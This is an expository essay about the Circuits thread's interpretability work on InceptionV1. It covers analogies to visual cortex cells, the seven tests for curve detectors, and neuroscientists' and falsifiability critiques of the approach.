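# Neuroscience analogies in the analysis of vision circuits, and how neuroscientists judged them

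## The network, the visual cortex and the Circuits thread

The Circuits thread is a series of nine articles about the inner workings of InceptionV1, a neural network that classifies images. A group led by Chris Olah at the AI company OpenAI wrote it, and the online journal Distill published it between March 2020 and April 2021. For each neuron they studied, the group asked what it responds to and which connections produce that response. Neuroscientists have asked roughly the same questions about cells in the visual cortex since the late 1950s. The group borrowed methods from neuroscience and likened some of the network's neurons to cells that neuroscientists had already described. They also argued that their task was easier than neuroscientists' because they could read every connection strength directly.

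To judge the comparison, a reader needs to know how both systems work and which of their resemblances engineers put there on purpose.

### From the retina to inferotemporal cortex

Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the brain. From there they follow two broad routes, the dorsal stream, which roughly handles where things are, and the ventral stream, which roughly handles what they are. Most of the thread's comparisons concern the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through the areas V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex. Cells in V1 respond to simple features such as an edge at a certain angle, cells in V4 to more complicated shapes, and many cells in inferotemporal cortex to objects and faces.

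A cell in V1 responds to only a small part of the visual field. That part, together with the pattern in it that changes the cell's firing, is the cell's receptive field. Neighbouring cells have neighbouring receptive fields, so V1 as a whole holds a map of the image. Receptive fields get larger further along the visual stream.

To find out what a cell responds to, an experimenter can vary one property of the stimulus and record the cell's firing at each value. A plot of the results is called a tuning curve. In the classic case, the stimulus is a bar of light and the property is its angle. The cell fires most at one orientation and less and less as the bar turns away from it. The method is limited because the experimenter has to choose the property in advance. Rotating a bar, for example, doesn't show how the cell responds to colour.

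### From the cat's cortex to the convolutional network

Neuroscience influenced computing long before anyone at OpenAI looked for influence in the other direction. Lindsay's *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) traces this influence back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found two main kinds of cell in cat V1: simple cells, which respond to a bar at an exact place, and complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that a complex cell probably collects input from several simple cells with the same preferred orientation but slightly different positions.

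In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima turned that idea into a working model, the Neocognitron. Its "S-cells", named after simple cells, were arranged in sheets, and every cell in a sheet applied the same small grid of weights at its own location in the image. Its "C-cells", named after complex cells, each combined several S-cells from one sheet. Fukushima stacked several pairs of these layers, each feeding the next, so that the model imitated the whole ventral stream as well as V1. It learned from repeated exposure to unlabeled images.

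Modern convolutional networks keep this plan but learn differently. Engineers train them on labelled examples with backpropagation, a procedure that works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. A small network of this type could classify handwritten digits in 1989. The breakthrough came in 2012, when AlexNet, an eight-layer network, far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs that the programs had to sort into a thousand categories. Since then designers have mostly pursued accuracy, and correspondence with biology, as Lindsay puts it, "is not a driving factor".

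### How a convolutional network computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. The first layer turns them into a larger stack of channels, and each later layer turns the previous layer's stack into a new one.

A channel gets its values from a filter, which is a small array of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the input, multiplies each input value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats this with the same weights. This operation is called convolution. Suppose a filter with the weights −1, 0, +1 moves along a row of six pixels with brightness 2, 2, 2, 9, 9, 9. The products cancel to 0 where the brightness is uniform and add up to 7 where it changes from dark to bright, so the filter works as a crude edge detector.

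On the reversed row, bright to dark, the same filter gives −7. Here the second step matters. After the sum, the network applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. So the neuron is active for one polarity of edge and silent for the other, much as a real cell cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. In full, the activity of channel *j* at position (*x*, *y*) is

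aⱼ(x, y) = ReLU( bⱼ + Σᵢ Σᵤ Σᵥ Wᵢⱼ(u, v) · aᵢ(x + u, y + v) )

where *i* runs over the channels of the layer before, *u* and *v* run over the positions inside the filter, W holds the weights and b is a constant. The weights between two layers therefore form an array with four dimensions, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, describe it: relative horizontal position, relative vertical position, input channel and output channel. Pick one input channel and one output channel and a small two-dimensional picture remains. It is positive where activity in the earlier neuron excites the later one and negative where it inhibits it. When the thread's authors speak of the connection between two neurons, this picture is usually what they have in mind.

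They also use the word "neuron" for a whole channel, which can mislead a reader who is thinking of cells. Each neuron in InceptionV1's first layer has 147 weights (seven by seven positions, times three colours) and applies the same weights at 12,544 places in the image. In a brain, each of those places would need its own cell, with its own synapses. Distill's count of roughly 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1 is therefore closer to a count of cell types than of individual cells.

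Neuroscientists use convolution too. In *Vision Part 3*, a lecture for students at the University of Edinburgh, Hennig predicts the responses of V1 cells by convolving an image with a model of their receptive field. He uses convolution as a convenient way to calculate what a sheet of similar cells would do, whereas the artificial network actually works by convolution. It applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron that detects an edge in the top left corner will detect the same edge in the bottom right.

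### InceptionV1

*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet, which set a new record in that year's ImageNet competition. It has 22 layers with weights. The thread is mostly about the first five stages, and the table below uses its names for them. The sizes come from the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Layer | Filter sizes | Grid of positions | Neurons (channels) | Widest image patch behind one response, in pixels |
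|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 | 7×7 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 | 11×11 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 | 19×19 |
| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 256 | 59×59 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 | 28×28 | 480 | 91×91 |

The grids shrink because of max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. Max pooling comes after conv2d0 and again after conv2d2, and it gives the network some of the complex cell's tolerance for small shifts. The 1×1 filters in conv2d1 mix the channels at a single position, so they can combine the outputs of several edge detectors from conv2d0 at that position but cannot use values from neighboring positions.

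From mixed3a onwards, each stage is an "Inception module", which splits into four parallel branches and stacks their outputs side by side. One branch uses 1×1 filters, one 3×3, one 5×5, and one pools first. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, a 1×1 step first reduces the input to fewer channels to save computation. The weights are therefore harder to read, because a neuron in mixed3b connects to the neurons of mixed3a through two sets of weights with a ReLU in between. The Circuits thread generally multiplies the two sets together and ignores the ReLU, so some of the weights it displays slightly simplify the network.

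The five stages contain 1,056 neurons, about a tenth of the total. Most neurons in conv2d0 respond to edges or colour contrasts, and by mixed3b some respond to curves and object boundaries. Seven more Inception modules follow, with neurons that respond to things like dog heads and cars, and a final layer scores each of the thousand categories.

### What the designers built in

Much of the likeness between InceptionV1 and the visual cortex is not a discovery, because engineers built it into the architecture. They gave the network local receptive fields, maps of the image, and receptive fields that grow with depth. Lindsay sensibly concludes that a convolutional network deserves credit as a model of the visual system only for similarities to the brain that nobody engineered.

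The content of the filters is the best candidate for an informative similarity between the network and the visual cortex. Szegedy and colleagues contrast their network on this point with an earlier model based on primate vision. That model's designers set its first filters by hand as Gabor filters, the fading stripes that neuroscientists use to describe simple cells. InceptionV1 learned all its filters from the training images. If it still has edge detectors in its first layer and curve detectors in its fifth, they are more informative than the growth of its receptive fields, which its architecture determines.

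Lindsay's review reports that trained networks resemble the visual system in some respects but not others. In a 2014 study of monkeys, the last layer of a network trained to recognise objects best predicted activity in inferotemporal cortex, and the layer before it best predicted activity in V4. Comparisons of individual units with neurons found similar sparseness of response and size tuning, but different object selectivity and orientation tuning. Signals in a network like InceptionV1 also travel only forwards, while the cortex has many connections that run backwards or sideways, so researchers generally treat such networks as models of only the first moments of seeing.

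### Looking for what a neuron responds to

Circuits researchers used feature visualization, a tool with no close equivalent in classical physiology. A feature visualization is an artificial image that a computer has optimized to excite one chosen neuron as much as possible. The computer starts with random noise. Because the network is a known mathematical function, the computer can calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activity. It makes the changes that increase the activity, then repeats the process. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), the thread's fifth article, argues that this establishes a causal link between the image's features and the neuron's activity, since every departure from the noise was made because it excited the neuron more.

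That seems right, but the image shows only an extreme case, and a neuron might respond more weakly to something quite different. The authors therefore added other checks. They collected the training photographs that excited the neuron most, and they plotted tuning curves from synthetic images, as a physiologist would. The neurons in that article respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other, so the authors drew such patterns, rotated them and varied the ratio between the two textures. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles.

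### The thread and its three claims

The opening essay, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), appeared on March 10, 2020, and set out the programme. All six authors gave OpenAI as their affiliation. A survey of the five early stages followed, then two articles on curve detectors, one on high-low frequency detectors, one on methods for displaying weights, and three on larger patterns in the network. The last of these, *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021), came out on April 8, 2021. The thread as a whole lists nine authors.

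A "thread" was Distill's experiment in publishing short pieces at an earlier stage than a normal paper, mixed with "critical commentary by experts in adjacent fields". Distill told readers to treat the contents as early exploratory research. Earlier authors in the thread decided which new articles to admit, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. This is less strict than ordinary peer review, so the commentary matters more.

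Olah and colleagues organised the programme around three claims, which they called speculative:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also rigorously study and understand.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

The authors defined a feature as a "direction", a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is often enough to represent a feature, but some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The third claim, universality, is about artificial networks. The authors only speculated that brains might learn similar features, and they described their evidence even for artificial networks as anecdotal.

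### Three kinds of response

The neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes of the University of Edinburgh responded to the thread in a signed comment, which Distill printed at the end of the eighth article, *Branch Specialization* (2021). Others talked to the authors privately. Olah and colleagues thank the vision scientist Brian Wandell, for example, for pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves and families of related neurons. Such acknowledgements show that the conversations took place and influenced the work, but they give only the authors' account and are weak evidence of what the critics thought of the result.

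A much larger literature covers the general questions of whether artificial networks are good models of the brain and what it would take to understand either. Lindsay's review is part of that literature. It appeared in January 2020, two months before the opening essay, so it cannot be a judgment of the thread, but its general rule about resemblances that nobody engineered also applies to the thread.

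Later experiments can provide evidence for or against the thread's claims even when the experimenters express no opinion of it. Some neuroscientists suggested to Olah's group that high-low frequency detectors might be a feature that artificial networks had revealed before anyone had found it in an animal. A laboratory that looks for such cells in recordings from visual cortex is testing that suggestion.

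## Interpretability as a natural science

If a search for high-low frequency cells in a brain failed, that would count against the suggestion that prompted it. Olah and colleagues wanted interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, to routinely make claims that could fail such tests. *Zoom In* describes a few neurons in InceptionV1, but much of it argues that researchers should study a network as a biologist studies an organism and judge a finding by whether it is true. Olah and colleagues drew on several sciences, including neuroscience, which they used mainly as a source of tests.

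### The argument of the essay

Olah and colleagues note that microscopes revealed cells and X-ray crystallography revealed the structure of DNA, each giving scientists new objects to study as well as a sharper view of old ones. They suggest that pictures of what single neurons respond to may be a similar but more modest step. Most interpretability researchers at the time wanted a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. Olah's group instead proposed treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious investigation, and spending thousands of hours on them.

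Olah and colleagues drew their diagnosis of the field from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, through conversations with Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers share a paradigm, which defines what they study, by what methods and to what standard. Without one, they struggle to be productive. Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was still "pre-paradigmatic" because its researchers disagreed about all three.

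The most pressing problem was the lack of a standard for judging interpretability research. Deep learning researchers tended to want a benchmark, a shared test that gives each interpretability method a score. Researchers from human–computer interaction preferred user studies, which measure whether an explanation helps the people who receive it. Both approaches mostly measure usefulness, whereas a natural scientist would want to know whether the explanation is correct. A false explanation may still make people more confident in a network, and a correct account of ten neurons may help nobody with a practical task.

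Olah and colleagues recommended studying small circuits because reliable claims about a whole network are very hard to make. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change, and if the prediction fails, their account was wrong. In their example, InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads over three layers, in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. If this account is right, removing the right-facing detector should make the network worse at classifying animals that face right. In a conference talk later that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) reported that the network misclassified animals facing right after exactly this edit. A sharp test would also need the error rate on animals facing left, which should stay about the same.

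Falsifiability is Karl Popper's criterion, and it fits a little awkwardly with Kuhn's view of science. Kuhn held that working scientists usually treat a failed prediction as a puzzle to solve within their paradigm rather than a refutation. A circuits researcher would face the same choice when an edit has an unexpected effect. She could abandon her account of the circuit, or keep it and add another pathway.

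This rigour limits scope, as the authors admit, because a statement about a circuit covers far less than a statement about the model. They hoped that "with sufficient effort" researchers could break large statements down into small ones, but the essay contains no example of anyone doing so. According to Olah's slides, the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and no one fully understood any non-trivial network.

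The essay ends with a defence of qualitative work. According to the essay, scientists neglected the microscope for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. It argues that this qualitative result changed the world, so interpretability researchers needn't be embarrassed by their pictures. I doubt anyone would dispute the weaker claim that a finding can matter before anyone has quantified it.

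Hooke's example does not help us decide whether a particular qualitative finding is right, though. Anyone who argues from Hooke has picked a drawing that turned out to be accurate, and a general theory of cells came more than 170 years after it.

### What each science contributed

Olah and colleagues modeled the form of the essay's three claims on that theory. In 1839 Theodor Schwann stated that the cell is the unit of structure and physiology in living things, that it is both a distinct entity and a building block, and that cells form freely, much as crystals do. The last claim was badly wrong, since cells come from the division of other cells. Olah and colleagues took the mistake as encouragement that a strong claim is worth stating even if it may prove false. This is a good principle as long as someone has a way to find out which claims are false. It is harder to apply to their own claims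 than to Schwann's, because they offered them partly as empirical statements and partly as advice on useful ways to think about networks, and experiments cannot refute advice.

From systems biology they took the circuit motif, a pattern that recurs in a complicated graph, such as the network of genes that switch one another on and off. A biologist who understands one motif has a head start wherever it recurs. The essay names three in InceptionV1:

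- Equivariance: a family of neurons detects rotated copies of the same thing, and the weights that connect them rotate to match.
- Unioning over cases: the network handles two cases separately and then merges them, as with the left-facing and right-facing dog heads.
- Superposition: the network spreads one feature over several neurons that mainly do something else. One layer has a neuron for cars, with wheels below and windows above, and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that respond mostly to dogs.

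The authors thought motifs might eventually matter more than individual circuits. But Olah pointed out in his slides that biologists find motifs systematically in very sparse graphs, while the layers of a convolutional network are dense. Biologists can count how often a pattern occurs and compare the count with chance, whereas the essay's authors identified motifs by noticing them.

The essay uses taxonomy and anatomy as thought experiments about universality. If the same features form in every network, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and look up each new model's features in it. If every animal species had an unrelated anatomy, anatomists would probably study humans, a few domestic animals and little else. If features were not universal, interpretability researchers would likewise have to pick a handful of important models and hope that they stopped changing.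 The comparison is useful because it shows that without universality, the first two claims could still be true of InceptionV1, but few people would have a reason to care about that model.

None of these sciences helps anyone decide whether a given neuron detects curves. Visual neuroscience had a tradition of evaluating such claims, which, as Olah told his audience, machine learning lacked.

### Seven tests of a curve detector

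The group's main example was a family of neurons in mixed3b that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. They chose curves as a middle case, since almost everyone accepts that networks contain edge detectors, while many researchers doubt that they contain detectors for ears or faces. The essay gives seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

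| Test | What the group did and found | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to excite the neuron, and reliably got curves | Machine learning |
| Dataset examples | Collected photographs that excite the neuron. The strongest responses came from curves at the expected angle, moderate ones from imperfect or tilted curves | Visual neuroscience |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves of varied angle, curvature and background. The neuron fired only near its own angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Visual neuroscience |
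| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs. As one neuron fell silent the next began to fire, and the family covered all 360 degrees | Visual neuroscience |
| Feature implementation | Read a method of detecting curves from the incoming weights | Weights |
| Feature use | Followed the outgoing weights to neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Set all the weights by hand, and got neurons that behave much like the originals | Weights |

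The tests borrowed from neuroscience compensate for one another's weaknesses. Photographs show how a neuron behaves in ordinary use, but the curves in them appear with other features, such as wheels and rims, and the neuron may be responding to those instead. Drawings remove the other features but may be unlike anything the network processes in practice. Only joint tuning shows that the neurons form a family.

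Physiologists can rarely attempt to read the weights. A curve detector in mixed3b receives input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. In the five-by-five grid of weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, so the later neuron adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point. The weights from a simpler detector with the opposite orientation are negative at the same points. The group also found many smaller weights whose role they didn't understand. The last test goes furthest, and *Curve Circuits* (2021) later described the hand-built version in full.

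Feature visualization fits neither group neatly. It uses the weights, but nobody has to read or understand them.

Some of the tests are harder to apply to other neurons. For a neuron that responds to dog heads, the group had to render a three-dimensional model from many angles to get synthetic examples, though the weight-based tests were still easy. Such a neuron also has more rival explanations to rule out. Olah asked how anyone could know that one of them wasn't responding to snouts over a wide area, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualization produced eyes, snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which counts against both explanations.

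### Do the tests meet neuroscience's standards?

Olah and colleagues wrote that their arguments "seem to meet the evidentiary standards we understand to be used in neuroscience". They hedged the claim twice and cited no source for those standards, so readers have to make the comparison themselves.

They are probably right when the claim is that a neuron has a certain tuning. A physiologist who shows that a cell prefers curves at one angle generally relies on responses to photographs or drawings, recorded from a noisy cell in a limited session. The group had unlimited sessions and no noise, and they could also read the wiring. They claimed only what the evidence supported, which was that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron has its own orientation, and that any other effective stimulus is rare or weak.

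The evidence is weaker in two other respects. Neuroscientists normally want to see a result in more than one animal, and the essay calls its evidence from other networks anecdotal. They also want to know whether an animal's behaviour depends on the cells, which they can investigate by silencing them. None of the seven tests does this. Feature use comes closest, but it shows only that later neurons receive the signal, and the final classification might hardly change without that signal.

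Neuroscience's standards have also changed. In *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) call measuring single neurons' responses the canonical first approach to the nervous system and note that it has led to several Nobel Prizes. But they also cite recent experiments that cast doubt on how much a population of cells needs selective members, and they see neuroscience moving towards the study of populations. The seven tests would have satisfied neuroscientists in Hubel and Wiesel's time more easily than those working in 2020.

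### The advice of neuroscientists

The acknowledgments of *Zoom In* thank neuroscientists for "sharing hard-won lessons about methodological weaknesses in our work", but spell out only Brian Wandell's. In 2019 he pushed the authors "on not using tuning curves" and on the importance of families of neurons, which they think made their work much stronger.

The wording could mean that Wandell criticised the group for not using tuning curves, or that he advised them against using any. The first reading is much more likely, because joint tuning is one of the seven tests, later articles in the thread also plotted tuning curves, and the group would be unlikely to thank a critic for advice while doing the opposite. If so, the joint tuning test follows both parts of his advice by putting the tuning curves for a whole family of neurons on one plot. Plotting them together shows that the neurons divide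 the range of angles among themselves, whereas a single curve shows only which angle one neuron prefers.

The authors also credit Nick Barry and Sophia Sanborn with engaging deeply on possible connections to neuroscience, and they thank Bruno Olshausen, Michael Eickenberg, Philip Sabes and several others for comments and support. Olah had presented the ideas informally at the Redwood Center for Neuroscience. The essay does not report any objections from those listeners.

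### Leavitt and Morcos on falsifiability

Seven months after the essay came a more public criticism, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and cited *Zoom In* several times as an example. Leavitt and Morcos both worked at Facebook AI Research and had previously published neuroscience. They called for falsifiable claims, as the essay had, and thought the field was not producing enough of them.

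Leavitt and Morcos used saliency maps as a cautionary example. These maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a network's decision. Other researchers reset networks' weights to random values and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, often produced similar ones. The maps had looked convincing because people also find edges important. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that researchers should be most suspicious of the pictures that feel most intuitive.

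They traced the habit of describing neurons by their preferences to neuroscience, though they didn't call it a mistake there. DeepMind (2018), describing earlier experiments by Morcos and others, came closer to that criticism. It pointed out that researchers in both fields had concentrated on neurons that were easy to interpret, such as the "Jennifer Aniston neurons" found in human patients, without knowing how much these mattered compared with the majority, which were hard to interpret.

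Leavitt and Morcos had tested one version of the worry in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. They scored each neuron from 0 (the same average activity on every class of image) to 1 (activity on a single class), then trained networks with a penalty on the average score. One network kept its accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5, and another became more than 2% more accurate. Meta AI (2020), in an account for general readers, compared selective neurons to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel it. The result doesn't transfer directly to curve detectors, because a neuron that responds to curves in wheels, cups and clocks may have a low class score and still be useful. Leavitt and Morcos also mention a study in which removing neurons with strong orientation selectivity did more damage than removing weakly selective ones.

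The position paper also describes three assumptions that a picture of a neuron's preferred stimulus can encourage, and the seven tests address some of them better than others. One assumption is that the picture represents how the neuron generally behaves. The tests with photographs, drawings and rotations check this, so the complaint that such work rests only on visualization or qualitative properties is unfair to the research on curve detectors.

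Another claim is that the neuron is responsible for a definite part of the network's task. Leavitt and Morcos rank hypotheses about this from weakest to strongest. The weakest is "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN [deep neural network] function", which they consider too vague to refute. It is uncomfortably close to the essay's first claim, that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. The next hypothesis predicts only that selective neurons exist, and a better one predicts that removing them will lower accuracy. The strongest predicts that removing curve neurons will hurt the network especially on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It also includes a comparison of this damage with the effect of removing a "curve direction" spread over many neurons.

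Most of the seven tests establish that curve detectors exist and explain how they work, but don't reach the upper half of the ladder. Editing weights does go higher, and the dog-head edit resembles the strongest hypothesis because it predicted which images the network would get wrong. But weight editing isn't one of the seven tests. A further problem is that the essay's features can be directions and need not be single neurons, so an experiment showing that single neurons are unimportant would not refute its first claim.

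The remaining assumption is that the chosen neurons represent the network. Ten well-understood curve detectors provide no evidence about neighbouring neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) gives an example from the same five early stages of the network, using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activity as a larger set of features with only a few active at once. The method separated one conv2d1 neuron that Olah's group had been unable to categorise into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabor patterns. This supports the essay's preference for directions over neurons and shows how much a neuron-by-neuron survey could miss.

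The tests most clearly lack a threshold for success. The essay reports that the hand-built neurons "significantly mimic" the originals without stating how close they would have to be, and it has no control like the random weights that exposed the flaws in saliency maps. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, a later abstract on the Vision Sciences Society's website, addresses a related question by introducing a score for how well an extracted circuit can stand in for the full network. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score, but with about 13% of the connections, the typical circuit reached 188%. The researchers suspect that this is because the full network needs inhibition to settle competition between pathways. Whatever the reason, a circuit that outperforms the network it came from is not a straightforward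 copy of part of it, so a high score alone can't show that an account is correct.

The complaint has softened since 2020 but persists. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates the hypotheses of causal and mechanistic interpretability as weakly to moderately falsifiable, which it considers an improvement on the work that Leavitt and Morcos criticised. It sets three conditions for a claim that could guide repairs to a network: a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure. *Zoom In* promised predictable effects, but it recognised that polysemantic neurons may not be stable causal units. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections, and it is hard to state what editing that weight should do.

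### A natural science of artificial things

Networks are made by people and consist of mathematics, which makes "natural science" an odd label.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept that interpretability is a natural science, though an unusual one, and call it "The Strange Science". Physicists observe a phenomenon and work towards equations that describe it, whereas interpretability researchers have the equations from the start, along with exact measurements and perfectly repeatable experiments, and still don't understand what the system does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count these researchers as natural scientists because they propose and try to refute conjectures about why a network generalises as it does, and seldom prove theorems.

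Ayonrinde and Jaburi include falsifiability in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the current name for the kind of research the Circuits thread pursued. They also supply a standard of success that *Zoom In* lacks. An explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps, not just its outputs, match the network's activity layer by layer. By this standard, a hand-built circuit whose last neurons respond to curves would have passed only part of the test, because its earlier layers would also have to match InceptionV1's.

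Ayonrinde and Jaburi's comparison with physics also differs from the comparison with Hooke, who could see cells through his lens. They think features are generally unseen things that researchers have to posit, like subatomic particles, rather than neurons or weights. If they are right, examining neurons more closely won't settle which features a network has, and two researchers with complete access to the same weights could posit different features.

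Treating interpretability as a natural science depends on a conjecture, called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. *Zoom In* rests on much the same belief, which it attributes to thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. This belief is much harder to test than a claim about a circuit. Editing the weights can refute an account of the dog-head pathways, but a neuron that nobody understands doesn't refute the belief, because it may only need more study.

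## Gabor filters, simple cells and complex cells

InceptionV1 resembles the visual cortex most closely in its first two layers. Olah's group called many of the first-layer neurons Gabor filters, after the function that neuroscientists use to describe simple cells. They named some second-layer neurons "complex Gabors" and likened them to complex cells. School trigonometry is enough to check this likeness, which holds better for one property of complex cells than for another.

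### Simple and complex cells in the cat

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) described 303 cells they had recorded in anaesthetised cats. They had first tried round spots, which work well on cells in the retina, without success. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they got their first strong response in 1958. After several hours with one cell, they slid a black dot into their ophthalmoscope and the cell "went off like a machine gun". They found that such cells respond to bars and edges at a particular angle.

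Hubel and Wiesel classified 233 of the 303 cells as simple. The receptive field of a simple cell has regions where light raises the cell's firing and regions where light suppresses it, with straight, parallel borders between them. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, so lighting the whole field at once has little or no effect. Hubel and Wiesel could usually use a map of these regions to predict how the cell would respond to a shape they had not yet tested. A cell responded strongly to a bar only if the bar's position and angle were nearly exact. Turning the bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

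The other 70 cells were complex. They were just as selective for angle, but they responded to a bar or edge almost anywhere in the receptive field, and maps made with small spots did not predict their responses. Complex cells also varied considerably. One responded to a vertical edge anywhere along about 16 degrees of the visual field, but only if the light side was on the left. Reversing the edge's polarity, so that the light side was on the right, suppressed the cell. Another cell fired both when a bar of light came on and when it went off, wherever the bar fell.

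Hubel and Wiesel proposed a hierarchy to explain these cells. In the first stage, a simple cell would collect input from cells in the thalamus whose small round receptive fields lie in a row and together form a bar. In the second stage, a complex cell would pool the output of simple cells whose receptive fields have staggered positions, so an edge anywhere in the area they cover would excite at least one of them, and through it the complex cell.

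They had no direct evidence for this wiring. Ideally, they wrote, one would find all the cells that project to a given cortical cell and examine them one by one, but the techniques of the time seemed "hopelessly inadequate". They called the scheme tentative and asked readers not to take it literally. In their drawing of the complex cell, all the simple cells have the same polarity, so the scheme explains the complex cell's tolerance for position, but the cell would still prefer one polarity.

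### The Gabor function

Neuroscientists later found a compact formula for the light and dark regions of a simple cell. Mély and Serre, in *Towards a theory of computation in the visual cortex*, give the weight at horizontal position *i* and vertical position *j* as

w(i, j) = exp( −(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ² ) · cos( 2πu/λ + φ )

where u = i cos θ + j sin θ and v = −i sin θ + j cos θ.

The cosine makes the stripes, and the exponential makes them fade towards the edges of the patch. The angle θ sets the orientation of the stripes, with u the distance across them and v the distance along them. The wavelength λ is the distance from one light stripe to the next. The width σ sets how quickly the pattern fades, and the aspect ratio γ sets how long the patch is compared with its width. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways without moving the patch.

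Phase is the most important parameter for the comparison with InceptionV1. For example, a filter seven pixels wide might have vertical stripes, with λ = 4 and σ = 1.5. At φ = 0°, the weights in its middle row are 0, −0.41, 0, 1, 0, −0.41, 0, so it responds strongly to a thin light line on a dark background. At φ = 90°, they are −0.14, 0, 0.80, 0, −0.80, 0, 0.14, so it responds strongly to an edge with the light side on the left. Setting φ to 180° reverses the signs of the φ = 0° weights, and the filter then responds strongly to a dark line on a light background.

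The standard model of a simple cell multiplies the image by these weights, adds up the products and sets a negative sum to zero. A first-layer neuron in InceptionV1 does the same computation, but engineers chose that computation, so only the learned weights count as evidence of a deeper similarity.

Calling a filter a "Gabor" commits a researcher to little. Such a filter looks like a small striped patch that fades at the edges, and quite different theories of vision predict patches like this. Mély and Serre note that another family of functions, the derivatives of a bell curve, also fits simple cells extremely well.

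### The energy model

The usual mathematical account of complex cells came from work on motion. In *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion*, Adelson and Bergen (1985) wanted a detector that gives a steady signal when something moves steadily. A single linear filter doesn't do this, because its output swings between positive and negative as a striped pattern drifts across it, passing through zero while the pattern is still moving. A black bar also gives the opposite output from a white bar moving in the same way.

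Adelson and Bergen's model uses two filters that differ only in phase, by 90 degrees. As a pattern drifts, one filter's output follows the cosine of the pattern's position and the other's follows the sine. The model squares both outputs and adds them, and since sin² + cos² = 1, the total stays constant. Squaring also removes the sign, so an edge with its light side on the left gives the same total as one with its light side on the right. Adelson and Bergen called this total the energy and pointed out that many complex cells also respond steadily to a drifting pattern.

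Their filters covered time as well as space, which made them selective for the direction of motion. The same calculation works for a still image, and Mély and Serre use that version to explain why complex cells respond similarly to a white bar on black and a black bar on white. They attribute the cells' tolerance to changes in position separately, to the pooling that Hubel and Wiesel proposed.

### What Olah's group found

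Most neurons in conv2d0, the first layer of InceptionV1, are either Gabor filters or colour-contrast detectors, which respond where a colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue next to yellow. The group had found mostly these two kinds in the first layer of every vision model they looked at, and in some networks the two kinds form in separate branches. But they called InceptionV1's versions "messy". They guessed that the training signal had barely reached the early layers, because the network predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train, but said they had no way of knowing. If they were right, some of the difference between these filters and tidy Gabor functions comes from the training methods of 2014 and has no bearing on vision.

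The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The group called the partner a "reciprocal" Gabor filter, and in the formula it is the same filter with φ shifted by 180 degrees. Such pairs are useful in a network with ReLUs, because a neuron that detects edges with the light side on the left passes on nothing about edges with the light side on the right. If later layers use both kinds of edge, the network needs a second neuron.

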